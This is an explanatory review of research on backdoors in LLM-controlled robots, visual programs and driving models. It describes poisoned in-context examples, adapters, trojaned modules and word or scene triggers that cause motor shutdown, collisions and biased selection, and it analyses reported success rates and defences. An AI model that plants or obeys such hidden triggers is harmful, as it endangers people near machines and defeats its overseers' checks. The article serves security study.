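# Backdoored robots and visual programs: disabled motors, forced collisions and discriminatory outputs

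## How a hidden trigger gets into a robot or a visual program

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a computer program or a trained model and that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Researchers began to demonstrate backdoors in image-recognition models around 2017. They have since turned to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, including program code, in reply to a request. They now also study embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them through a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. Where a language model controls such a machine, a backdoor can affect how a wheel or an arm moves as well as what text the model produces.

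*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security research, names self-driving vehicles, industrial robot arms and household robots as the areas where such misbehaviour could have serious physical consequences. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one newer type of robot model as already widely used in safety-critical robotics. Neither statement shows how many of these machines work around people today. The evidence on attacks comes largely from simulators. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 58 records of attack research up to August 2026 and found that a growing share of tests were on mobile robots, four-legged robots and robot arms, but a large fraction were still mainly in simulation.

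### From a sentence to a motor

Suppose someone tells a household robot to microwave the bread. The robot has no built-in routine for that request, so its software sends a language model a prompt containing the request and a few in-context examples, each pairing another request with a program that carries it out. The model infers from these examples how to do the task, without any retraining, and writes a short program for it. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes a program for this task: walk to the kitchen, find the microwave, put the bread in, switch the microwave on, and switch it off.

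Each step calls a prewritten function. The function for finding the microwave may send the camera image to a vision model, which returns a position. The walking function plans a route and converts it into speeds. Those speeds go to the motor controllers, often through ROS 2, a widely used software layer that carries messages between a robot's parts. The controllers drive the actuators, which are the motors, brakes and grippers that produce movement. The language model then receives information about the new situation and can correct its plan. A robot that works like this is a code-driven agent. A visual program works in much the same way. A language model writes a program that calls vision modules in turn to answer a question about an image or to edit it.

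A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns a camera image and an instruction directly into movements, without writing a program first. For the robot arm that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested in *AttackVLA*, each output consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper, from open to closed.

A code-driven agent is easier to check than a VLA because it produces a program that a person or other software can inspect before anything moves. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues treats this inspection as a natural security checkpoint. A VLA outputs only numbers, and its training can build the attacker's behaviour into its movements without the model producing a plan in words.

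Still, a readable program offers limited protection because it lists functions by name without showing their code. A line that tells the robot to put the bread in the microwave looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with the function behind it.

### What counts as a backdoor

The trigger is whatever activates the planted behaviour. It can be a word in the request, an object in front of the camera, a whole scene, or a state of the robot itself. Guo and colleagues used a robot arm's starting position as the trigger and reported attack success above 90% across five VLAs and five real-world tasks. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a trigger based on the robot's own recent sequence of actions. A filter that looks for odd words or suspicious objects would miss both of these triggers.

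Poisoning means planting a backdoor by altering the examples, training data or stored knowledge from which a model learns. For training data the arithmetic is simple. If a set contains N clean demonstrations and M altered ones, the poisoning rate is M / (N + M). Li and colleagues set it at 4%, one altered demonstration in twenty-five. Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

−E_clean[log f(a | x)] − E_poisoned[log f(a | x)]

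Here x is the image and instruction, a is the movement in the demonstration, and f(a | x) is the probability the model gives to that movement. E is the average over the clean or the poisoned demonstrations. The model learns its ordinary task from the left-hand term and the attacker's task from the right-hand term at the same time. Because the attacker also trains the model on ordinary tasks, good performance on them is no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

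In a backdoor attack, the user is usually the victim and may have made an innocent request, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and words commands to get past the model's safety training. To jailbreak a robot, the attacker must also obtain a plan that the robot can carry out. Huang and colleagues note that many improvised jailbreaks fail at this point because the plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist.

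An ordinary software break-in can bypass the model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on the network connection between the model and a cleaning robot. The model correctly orders the robot to stop, but the attacker replaces the order with one to continue. This requires no trigger, but the attacker needs access to the connection while the robot is working.

These categories overlap. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) assigns backdoors to a model's training and fine-tuning, and prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the material that a model reads) to the time of use. Poisoned in-context examples fit neither category well, because they involve no training but still install a dormant behaviour that a particular condition activates. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by classifying attacks by where the attacker first gained a hold on the system, and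 by recording the method and the trigger separately. Classifying by starting point seems more useful for judging harm, because it also shows what access the attacker needed.

### Three places to enter

The easiest way to plant a trigger is through the prompt. An attacker who can change the in-context examples or standing instructions does not need access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. The supplier of a ready-made controller can already change the prompt. *Silent Sabotage* assumes such a supplier and compares the arrangement to using a customised chatbot from OpenAI's GPT Store. The customer connects a robot to the service, and the supplier has written a harmful instruction into the model's standing instructions that takes effect only under a certain condition.

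How well poisoned in-context examples work seems to depend on the model. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier method, BadChain, on three models that had received extra training for driving decisions. Its success rate ranged from 5.6% to 48.4%, compared with an average of over 85% on general reasoning tasks with models that lacked such training. Poisoned examples may therefore threaten a robot that runs on a general-purpose model more than one whose developers trained it for its job, but a single comparison on models as old as GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 is weak evidence for a general rule.

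An attack through the weights takes more preparation. The attacker either plants altered demonstrations in data that others will train on, or does the training and gives the result away. Jiao and colleagues assume the second method, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further for a particular task), publishes it on a platform such as Hugging Face, and relies on its good scores to attract users. With a word as the trigger, a poisoning rate of 7.5% was enough for nearly 100% attack success on two of their models. The attacker can also publish an adapter, a smaller add-on file of weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model. People share adapters through open repositories. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), a poisoned adapter produced harmful structured commands that passed through ROS 2 to the robot's actuators.

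Activating a backdoor can require quite different access from planting it. In the design by Jiao and colleagues, an attacker who uses a rare word as the trigger must break into the running system and insert the word into the model's input. If the trigger is a scene, the attacker can activate it without breaking in, either by placing an ordinary object at the roadside or by waiting for a matching scene to occur. In a variant that uses stored knowledge, the attacker adds entries to a database that the agent consults, and the agent retrieves the entry containing the trigger when it encounters a matching situation.

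The last way in is through the software modules that the model's program calls. The attacker has to get a component installed, for instance as a library, an outside vision model or part of an update. Huang and colleagues describe one such attack, TrojanRobot, which places a tampered vision-language model between a robot's planner and its perception. The planner itself need not be tampered with. The added model behaves normally until a particular object comes into view, and then it alters the user's instructions.

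The lowest level at which an attacker can hide a trigger is firmware, the software stored in a device's own electronics. A motor controller with altered firmware can ignore a command that the language model wrote correctly. To alter the firmware, an attacker needs a way to write to the device, such as physical access, control of its update channel or a security flaw, which commercial robots sometimes have.

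Some attacks require the attacker to tamper with two parts of the system. In the contextual backdoor attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker poisons in-context examples to make the language model call a certain function, and also supplies that function, with a harmless-looking description, during what appears to be a regular update. This requires much more access than poisoning a few examples alone.

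The research covers these routes unevenly. Of the 58 attack records in the 2026 survey, 16 concern models, training data and other supplied components; 6 concern the messaging layer, networks and outside services; and only 2 concern in-context examples, memory and similar material. The survey warns against reading such counts as probabilities, since they reflect what researchers have chosen to study.

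### Lost movement, harmful movement and biased selection

An attacker can use any of these routes for different ends. One is loss of movement control, where the machine stops responding to commands because its motors have shut down, its brakes have failed or the model controlling it has frozen. The damage depends almost entirely on where the machine is when this happens. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops in a hallway is a nuisance, but a train could hit a vehicle that stops on a level crossing.

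Harmful movement means the machine still works but uses its strength or speed in the wrong way. Jiao and colleagues, for example, tested attacks meant to make a car accelerate towards an obstacle and a household robot put a knife on a bed. Huang and colleagues point out that a command to move forward is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person, so a filter that judges commands only by their wording will miss the danger.

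A visual program can discriminate without controlling a robot. Many visual programs contain a selection rule, which decides which people or objects the rest of the program acts on. If someone alters that rule to pick people by race, the output will discriminate even when every later step runs without error.

Liu and colleagues (2024) also list two aims less related to movement or unequal treatment: wasting computing time until the agent becomes slow or stuck, and sending private images to the attacker.

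### What the success rates measure

Attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs, but studies can measure it differently. The 2026 survey separates success in planning from success in execution. If 90 plans out of 100 follow the attacker's goal but only 60 end in the physical state the attacker wanted, the rates are 90% and 60%, and a paper that reports only the higher one overstates what the machine did. For attacks that only aim to make a robot fail, Li and colleagues define attack success as one minus the task success rate, which also counts failures unrelated to the attack. A robot that drops the cup in 15% of trials with no attacker involved would have an attack success rate of 15%.

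False activation means that the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is absent, and papers also differ in how they measure it. The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues counts the defective programs that the model writes when the request contains no trigger word. Such a program does no harm until the robot also sees the trigger object, so the figure is not a rate of harmful acts. Jiao and colleagues measured false alarms in scenes built to closely resemble the trigger scene, and found rates from 2% to 42%. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where most scenes look nothing like the trigger.

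A user might notice a backdoor if the model performs worse than expected when the trigger is absent, but this depends on which model the user compares it with. In one driving simulator, GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 68.8% of cases before any extra training and in 100% after clean training. The version with a backdoor tied to a scene chose correctly in 78% of cases without the trigger. That is conspicuously worse than the cleanly trained model, by 22 points, but a user who knew only the original model would see an improvement.

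None of these figures is the probability of an accident. Success rates also depend on which trials are counted. In Jiao and colleagues' test with stored knowledge, the attack succeeded in 35.5% of all trials but in 100% of those in which the agent retrieved the poisoned entry.

An invented case takes this further. Imagine a delivery robot in an office building with a backdoor whose attack success rate is 90%. The robot runs 10,000 errands a year and meets its trigger on two of them. The planted behaviour then occurs 1.8 times a year on average, or on 0.018% of errands. If one occurrence in ten injures somebody, the expected number of injuries is 0.18 a year for that robot. If only one robot in a thousand carries the backdoor, the average over all robots is a thousand times smaller again. In general:

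chance of injury per errand = chance that the robot has the backdoor × chance that the trigger appears × attack success rate × chance that the behaviour injures someone

An experiment that reports 90% has measured only one of these four factors, and the formula leaves out false activation. If the planted behaviour also appears on one in a thousand errands without the trigger, that adds about ten occurrences a year, more than five times as many as the trigger causes. The calculation also changes if the attacker can bring the trigger into the building on a chosen day, when a chosen person is standing in front of the robot. The trigger is then certain to appear, and that person faces close to a 90% chance that the robot does what the attacker planned.

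## A small robot car whose motors switch off

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor on a physical JetBot, a toy-sized open-source robot car that runs on a small NVIDIA computer. On an indoor track, the backdoor made the car switch off its own motors in 82% of 60 trials, and the user lost control of it. The researchers altered half of the in-context examples in the prompt of the language model that wrote the car's programs, without retraining the model. Their method also assumes that the attacker has supplied a function for those programs to call.

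### How a few examples change the program

The language model in a code-driven agent imitates its in-context examples, so an attacker who changes the examples can change which functions the model calls. In Liu and colleagues' contextual backdoor attack, the attacker leaves some examples clean and changes the others by putting an everyday word in the request and a call to an extra function in the program. The model then writes ordinary programs for most requests but adds the extra call when the word appears.

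The extra function has a plausible name and description, and it usually works as described. In one of the paper's illustrations, it slows the car down. Its code also checks the camera image for a particular object, and the harmful part runs only if that object is there.

The car therefore misbehaves only when the word and the object occur together. If the user leaves out the word, the program lacks the extra function call, and the car can drive past the object without reacting. If the user includes the word but the object is absent, the function runs and works normally. A tester would have to use the word while the object is present to notice anything wrong.

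Needing a particular kind of word in the command hardly hinders the attacker. Liu and colleagues chose several words with similar meanings that people might well use when telling a car how to drive, so users supply that half of the trigger unintentionally. In lane-keeping tests with the same car, the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with words from the poisoned examples, in 75% and 85% with two related words not in those examples, and in 83% on average when the user misspelled the word.

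Ordinary words are also hard to filter out. In a separate image-reasoning task, the researchers tried ONION, a tool that looks for words that seem out of place. It detected only 2 of 20 poisoned requests.

The attacker can use the object to choose when and where the attack happens, since the study assumes that the attacker can put things where the robot operates. However, Huang and colleagues note that lighting and camera angle can make visual triggers unreliable.

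The attack needs only a few examples, but they take a good deal of preparation. The researchers used language models to improve the examples over 20 rounds. In each round, the target model wrote a program from the current examples, another model judged the result, and a third reworded the examples without changing their code. In the image-reasoning task, the full method had an attack success rate of 90.5%, compared with 20.6% for eight examples drawn at random from the original pool. In most experiments, half of the examples in the prompt were poisoned. Anyone who read such a prompt could see the extra function in them, but the users in this scenario do not know what the examples contain.

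The paper lists five modes of attack for the hidden code: malicious behaviours (such as driving into something), reduced availability, shutdown control, biased content and privacy extraction. In the availability test, the hidden code started an unneeded image-generation job, which lengthened an image-editing task from 3.1 seconds to 12.3. In the privacy test, the JetBot photographed the faces of people nearby and sent the pictures to the attacker, with a success rate of 90%.

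### Sixty trials on an indoor track

For the driving experiments, Liu and colleagues wrote about 50 examples, each pairing an instruction with a short program. They drew 12 at random, poisoned 6 of them, and gave all 12 to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated in 2024. The car's three tasks were to follow a lane, avoid hitting a car in front of it, and park in a slot with a barrier gate. It drove at 1 km/h in the first two tasks. Each task had one fixed command containing a trigger word. The researchers put the trigger object, which measured about 12 by 17 centimetres, outside the lanes so that it would not disturb the car's normal perception.

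In the shutdown trials, the harmful step was a command from the JetBot's own software that disables the motor driver, the electronics that supply current to the motors. Driving commands later in the program then have no effect. The attack succeeded in 49 of the 60 trials (82%).

Sixty trials leave a fair amount of uncertainty. One standard way to express it is the Wilson interval, whose limits are

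[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 49/60 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 70% to 89%. The paper gives only the combined figure for the three tasks. If each task had 20 trials and about 16 successes, the interval for any one of them would run from 58% to 92%.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow for other settings. The formula treats the trials as independent, but the researchers repeated three scenes with three commands on one track. A different room or a differently worded command could change the result in ways that repeating the same scenes would not reveal. The paper also does not explain the attack's 11 failures.

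Liu and colleagues also do not report how often the motors switched off without the trigger object in view. This would be a serious gap for most robot failures, but it matters less here because ordinary driving mistakes do not normally disable a motor driver. A failed drive would be much weaker evidence of an attack. In the paper's collision trials, the same car failed its task in 14 of 60 runs with no trigger object present, by leaving its lane, hitting the car in front or failing to park.

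The trials provide limited evidence about harm. At 1 km/h the car covers 28 centimetres a second, and a vehicle this small stops almost at once when its motors lose power. The researchers did not measure any injury or damage from the shutdown. They also did not report how long the car stayed off or whether a restart would have restored control, so it is unclear whether an owner would face a brief interruption or a broken product.

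### Household robots in simulation

Liu and colleagues used the same method on two systems for household tasks, both in simulation. These attacks caused harmful movement, and the robot kept working.

ProgPrompt is a system in which a language model writes programs for a household robot. The researchers hid the harmful code in a function that was supposed to take the robot into a room. When the request contained a trigger word and a certain phone lay on the coffee table, the robot was meant to throw the phone away. It did so in 82.5% of trials, with a false activation rate of 7.5%. The best of the three older attack methods in the comparison had a success rate of 70%, but a false activation rate of 25%.

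The robot completed only 18% of its household tasks before the attack and 16% after it. An owner would hardly notice a two-point drop in a robot that fails most of the time. The robot carried out the attacker's one simple action far more reliably than its owner's varied tasks, which also shows how immature the system was.

VoxPoser controls robot arms using a model's program, which produces a three-dimensional map of where the arm should and should not go. The backdoor altered this map so that the arm moved to the wrong object. Across 13 tasks, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of trials, and the false activation rate was 6.7%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. All the paper's VoxPoser percentages are rounded multiples of 1/30, so each may be based on as few as 30 trials.

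The attack had similar success rates on three quite different systems, so the JetBot result is less likely to be a quirk of one car. But the same team designed the attack, chose the triggers and wrote the hidden functions in every case, so the results are not independent confirmation.

### What poisoning adds to a malicious module

The attacker has to poison the examples and also get the harmful function onto the robot. Liu and colleagues assume this second step happens through a system update. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the attacker does not need to manipulate the agent. An attacker who can install code could add the harmful step to the function that drives the wheels, which almost every program calls, without tampering with the language model.

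Malicious modules are dangerous on their own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which a single malicious entry in a shared plugin registry can reach every agent that automatically installs community plugins. The TrojanRobot attack also relied on a tampered component and used no poisoned examples.

The paper's answer is that the malicious module is hard to find, because users do not see the code inside the function and developers who audited only the programs found nothing suspicious. But the module would be just as well hidden without the model, so this does not explain why the attacker should bother with the model.

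There are better reasons to poison the model, although the paper does not present them this way. The language model is usually the only part of the system that processes the user's request. A function that slows the car may receive a speed and have access to the camera, but it can't easily access the request itself. Poisoned examples let the attacker tie the harm to particular requests. They also lead the model to call the new function, which it might never do if none of its examples included that function. The standard functions remain unchanged, so comparing them with their official versions would not reveal the attack.

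Suppose, for illustration, that one test drive in ten includes a trigger word and, independently, one in a hundred has the trigger object in view. If the harmful code is in the ordinary driving function and responds to the object alone, it would activate about ten times in 1,000 test drives. If it also needs the word, it would activate about once. This is an advantage for the attacker, but a rarer object would achieve much the same without poisoning the model.

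To shut the car down, an attacker may need only poisoned examples and no malicious module, because the JetBot's standard software already contains a command that disables the motors. A poisoned model could write that command into the program, together with a check for the object, but anyone who read the program would see the instruction to switch off the motors. The main text of the paper does not show the shutdown code, so it is unclear whether the researchers used this visible version or a hidden module. A manufacturer could block the visible version by keeping the command off the list of functions available to the model, but a hidden module could still use it.

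A more basic doubt is how the poisoned examples would reach the victim. In-context examples work only while they are in the prompt, so the attacker has to control the prompt that accompanies the victim's requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infect a model through its online interface, or download a model, infect it and publish it on a site that resembles the original. But one customer's prompt does not normally affect another customer's answers, and a downloaded model does not include the examples unless someone packages them with it.

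The most plausible attacker is a supplier who sells or gives away the prompt and the function library as one package, or someone who has broken into that supplier's systems. Either could plant both parts of the attack with little extra effort. A customer who installs such a package already trusts its supplier with full control of the robot, so the backdoor mainly helps the supplier avoid being caught.

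It is also unclear how long the effect would last. Huang and colleagues ask whether such backdoors survive long conversations, where the poisoned examples make up a shrinking share of what the model reads. In a related test, Liu and colleagues added up to eight clean examples to the prompt in their image-reasoning task, and attack success fell from 95.2% to 80.6%.

### Follow-ups on newer models

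Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5, Davinci-002 and an early version of Google's Gemini, all now long out of date. In the image-reasoning task, Gemini had the highest attack success rate, at 94.3%, and also the highest false activation rate, at 19.0%. The researchers suspect that Gemini learned more readily from its examples, including the bad ones. If they are right, better models could be easier to poison. But a better model might also be more likely to notice that a function does not belong in a program, and we can't tell from the paper which effect would be stronger.

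No one appears to have published a repeat of the JetBot trials on a model from 2025 or 2026. *From Prompt to Physical Action* cites a 2025 journal version of the paper, and the 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists the attack among backdoors in robot planners, but neither citation adds new trials.

The closest follow-up on shutdown is *Silent Sabotage*, in which a hidden rule in the standing instructions makes a robot stop after a certain sequence of its own movements. The researchers tested three models, of which only Gemma 3 dates from 2025, on three types of simulated four-legged robot in three rooms, with ten trials for each combination. The attack counted as successful if the robot did not leave the room within four minutes, and it succeeded in 269 of 270 trials.

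That near-perfect score somewhat overstates the threat. The researchers inserted the trigger sequence into the robot's record of past actions by hand, so the trials show that the models followed the hidden rule but not how often the sequence would arise naturally. The robots also failed to get out in 30 of 270 runs without the trigger, so some of the 269 failures with the trigger would probably have happened anyway. And a command to stop is milder than a disabled motor, because the robot can remain standing under power.

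*From Prompt to Physical Action* includes tests on a physical robot car, but uses poisoned adapters instead of poisoned examples. The researchers attacked four small models, most from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack was meant to make the car turn left whenever the trigger phrase appeared, whatever the user had asked for. It succeeded in about 83% of cases across simulation and the physical car. The researchers then had another language model compare each command with the user's request before the car moved. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but raised the time from request to movement from under one second to between eight and nine seconds.

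In that time the JetBot would travel about two and a half metres at most, while a car at 50 km/h would travel well over 100 metres. The check also works only if the contradiction is visible in the command. A checker given a harmless function name, as in the contextual backdoor attack, would be unlikely to flag it.

Evidence on current models comes from outside robotics. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, a Claude Sonnet model and Mistral Large, and subverted programming tasks with success rates of up to 94.5%. Hidden instructions can evidently still cause harm in newer models, but these results don't show how well the JetBot attack would work on them.

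### When a stopped motor is dangerous

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault. An industrial robot arm bolted to the floor with working brakes should stay in place when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, assumes this kind of safe state, which engineers call fail-passive.

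Under the European standard EN 60204-1, a Category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately, while a Category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt. The JetBot shutdown resembles a Category 0 stop, except that an attacker chooses when it happens. On a level indoor floor at 1 km/h, the shutdown is harmless, and it could prevent a collision if the car were heading for someone's foot.

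On a slope, a vehicle that relies on its motors to hold it in place will start to roll once they lose power. On a gradient of one in twenty, ignoring friction, it would be moving at nearly 18 km/h after ten seconds. A parking brake that engages automatically would prevent this. But a brake designed to engage when the power fails may stay open if software disables only the motors, unless the manufacturer has linked the brake to the motors.

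The same applies to a load that a robot is holding up. If a lifting arm holds a box by motor force alone, with no brake or lock, the box falls when the motors switch off. From a height of one metre, it hits the floor at about 16 km/h. A gripper whose mechanism locks without power may instead keep squeezing the object or person it has caught.

When a car loses its motor in traffic, much of the danger comes from other vehicles. The car may still have brakes and steering, but the driver behind may not expect it to slow down, and a vehicle at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second. Once the car stops, it can block a junction or an ambulance, as driverless fleets have done.

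Legged robots are the clearest case in which cutting power causes the accident. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it needs its motors even to stand still. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) warns that a sudden loss of power makes the robot fall and may lead to further collisions. For emergency stops, it instead proposes a fallback controller, separate software that keeps the robot balanced and guides it into a stable posture. The work cell described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* is designed to keep the power on during an emergency stop for the same reason. According to that paper, no machinery standard yet covers how a legged robot should stop.

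Even a well-designed stop can fail. The controller in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) brought a simulated humanoid to a stable standing position from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, but failed from the other roughly 6,500. The paper notes that during a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. An attacker who disables the motors prevents the robot from doing either.

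Shutdown attacks are also a problem for safeguards that work by stopping the machine. Liu and colleagues tested one such safeguard on the JetBot, using a monitor that estimated the driving risk and halted the car when the risk was too high. In 20 tests, it cut the success rate of an attack meant to cause a crash from 95% to 25%, but reduced normal performance by 10%. Such a monitor doesn't help against a shutdown attack, because the car has already stopped. A fallback controller would be more useful for a humanoid or a vehicle on a hill, provided that neither the program written by the language model nor any function it calls can disable the motors and brakes that the controller needs.

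## Vehicles made to drive into obstacles

A car whose motors keep running can do more damage than one whose motors cut out, because it hits obstacles at speed. Liu and colleagues again used the contextual backdoor attack to test such collisions, first on the JetBot and then on a full-size vehicle. In the paper's illustration of a collision, the function that normally slows the car instead turns it towards the trigger object and speeds it up.

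### Failures on the indoor track

The JetBot drove each of its three tasks 20 times with the trigger object present and 20 times without it.

| Task | Failed with the trigger | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 20 of 20 (100%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Following another car | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Parking | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The failures without the trigger were ordinary driving mistakes. Liu and colleagues call the figures with the trigger attack success rates, but they do not say whether these include runs in which the car made an ordinary mistake. If they do, some of the attack's successes would have happened anyway. A simple correction assumes that whenever the attack had no effect, the car failed as often as it did without the trigger:

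a = (f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

f₁ and f₀ are the failure rates with and without the trigger, and a is the share of runs in which the attack itself worked. The result is 100% for lane keeping, 87% for following and 93% for parking, so the backdoor accounts for most of the failures even by this stricter measure.

An attack on a car this unreliable could be mistaken for one of its ordinary failures. But nobody would allow such a car in traffic, so the trials provide little evidence about a vehicle good enough to drive on a road.

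### A full-size vehicle on a closed road

For a more realistic test, the researchers used a PIXLOOP-Hooke, a full-size self-driving chassis on which a manufacturer can build a vehicle. They describe the complete vehicle as a beta version of a commercial product. They could not name the company behind its driving system because of a confidentiality agreement. GPT-3.5 turned the driver's command into a program that called the chassis's driving and braking functions.

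The test took place on a stretch of road closed to traffic. The researchers put cardboard boxes next to the lane and told the vehicle to go straight and stop behind the box. The trigger was an object the size of an A4 sheet of paper. The vehicle hit the boxes in eight of the ten runs with the trigger and stopped in time in all ten runs without it.

The vehicle missed twice because its software recognised the trigger object in only eight of the ten runs, according to its recorded camera data. The researchers attribute the two failures to distance and viewing angle, which is not surprising, since an A4 sheet 20 metres away takes up less than one degree of a camera's view. The 80% figure therefore mostly measures how well the vehicle recognised the object. An attacker could probably raise it with a larger object in a better position, and rain or darkness would probably lower it.

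In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn the driver and brake during the last half second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the warning came too late, because drivers take an average of 2.5 seconds to react. That is right if the driver is expected to intervene, but for automatic braking, reaction time matters less than the vehicle's speed, which the paper does not give. Hard braking on dry asphalt slows a car by roughly 7 metres per second every second, or about 13 km/h in half a second. A vehicle travelling at 10 km/h could stop in that time, but one travelling at 30 km/h would still hit the box at about 17 km/h.

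The paper also does not specify which part of the system applied the brakes. If it was a safety function separate from the program that GPT-3.5 wrote, an earlier intervention might have prevented these three collisions. The braking gives no reason to think so if the program itself applied the brakes.

Ten trials are enough to show that the trigger made a difference. Suppose it had made none, and eight collisions had fallen at random among the twenty runs. The chance that all eight would land in the ten runs with the trigger is

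C(10, 8) / C(20, 8) = 45 / 125,970

or about one in 2,800, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

The trials are much less informative about how often the attack would succeed. The 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for eight out of ten, and 0% to 28% for zero out of ten. A vehicle that crashed in 10% of ordinary runs would still have a 35% chance of completing ten without a collision. All the runs also used the same command, trigger object and stretch of road, in daylight.

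GPT-3.5 wrote the program for this vehicle but did not steer it from moment to moment. General-purpose models have only very recently begun to control real cars directly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four such models drive a Toyota Corolla at low speed round a course of cones in a car park. The models received camera frames and set the steering and speed, and the car could keep moving while they computed the next command. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

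DrivingBench, which did not involve a backdoor, suggests that few people will soon rely on a general-purpose chatbot to steer their car. A backdoor attack is more likely to target a model trained specifically for driving.

### Triggers trained into a driving model

Jiao and colleagues presented BALD, a set of attacks on such models, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. The attacker fine-tunes and publishes the model in all three versions, which differ in what activates the backdoor.

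The word version uses a rare phrase as its trigger. The researchers had a language model propose phrases that an untampered model would ignore, then trained the target model to reason its way to a wrong decision whenever the chosen phrase appeared. Adding the phrase to the input of clean fine-tuned models had little effect, changing accuracy by at most 8 percentage points.

The scene version reacts to an everyday object of a particular colour in the car's path. Training a model to do this without also reacting to similar scenes was difficult. An early version of the attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded 94% of the time, but the model also misbehaved in 96% of scenes that only resembled the trigger. Adding examples of these similar scenes with correct decisions cut that misbehaviour to 10%, but also cut the success rate to 18%.

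The researchers solved most of this problem by teaching the model an invented traffic rule. The model first states whether the rule applies to the scene. If it does, the model gives reasons for accelerating. Otherwise, it reasons normally. This brought the success rate back to 78%, with false alarms at 12%. The model also names the invented rule in its written reasoning, where an investigator could find it after a crash, although nobody is likely to read the reasoning while the car is moving.

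In the knowledge version, the entry the attacker adds to the database is accurate but contains a rare phrase that activates the backdoor. The entry describes a specific situation, such as a car of one make and colour with its hazard lights on, so that the vehicle retrieves it in that situation. An attacker with access to the database can later choose a different place or target by adding a new entry, without retraining the model.

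Jiao and colleagues tested these attacks on driving situations from HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, and nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real streets. For comparison, they ran BadChain on models trained on clean driving data. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with false alarms in near-miss scenes in brackets where the researchers measured them.

| Attack | Model | HighwayEnv | nuScenes |
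|---|---|---|---|
| Word | GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 | 100 for each | 100 for each |
| Scene | GPT-3.5 | 95.1 (13.1) | 78.0 (12.0) |
| Scene | LLaMA2 | 74.2 (22.6) | 86.0 (16.0) |
| Scene | PaLM2 | 100.0 (42.0) | 36.0 (2.0) |
| Knowledge | GPT-3.5 | 100.0 | 35.5 |
| Knowledge | LLaMA2 | 96.8 | 35.5 |
| Knowledge | PaLM2 | 95.2 | 35.5 |
| BadChain | GPT-3.5 | 12.9 | 22.0 |
| BadChain | LLaMA2 | 48.4 | 26.0 |
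| BadChain | PaLM2 | 5.6 | 10.0 |

The scene trigger is the most worrying of the three because it requires no break-in, but it is also the least predictable. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 65% for this version, but the rate for PaLM2 on nuScenes was only 36%. PaLM2 also had the highest false alarm rate on HighwayEnv and the lowest on nuScenes, so results on one set of scenes don't reliably predict results on another.

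The knowledge attack did poorly on nuScenes because the researchers described a common object, and the system often retrieved a different entry. Retrieval was much more reliable on HighwayEnv, where they described a rare and detailed situation. An attacker who wants a reliable trigger therefore has to choose a situation that seldom occurs unless the attacker stages it.

### From a written decision to a crash

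The driving results in the table are based on decisions the model gave as text. For HighwayEnv, a template turned the simulator's data into a sentence giving the time to collision in each of two lanes. The model had to choose the lane with more time, and the attack succeeded if it chose the other one. The simulator can carry out such decisions, but the published rates count wrong choices rather than collisions.

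The nuScenes test was further removed from driving, since no car moved, even in simulation. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the recorded street scenes and supplied the correct decisions. To test the scene trigger, the researchers had a language model write the object into the description. The attack succeeded if the target model answered that the car should accelerate.

This removes several difficulties that an attacker would face on a road. The description always mentioned the trigger object, whereas the PIXLOOP's camera missed it in two runs out of ten. The test also had no emergency braking to overrule the decision. The samples were small. The ordinary nuScenes test had 50 scenes and the knowledge test had 31, so the knowledge test's 35.5% is 11 cases. Three people checked 10 of GPT-4's 50 answers and agreed with about 90% of them. The researchers acknowledge the limited data and did not test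 any real-world system.

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier design, in which a football in the street makes a driving model produce a written instruction to accelerate. The paper points out that children might be playing with the ball. As in the later design, the model's output is only text, so whether the car reaches the children depends on what happens after the instruction.

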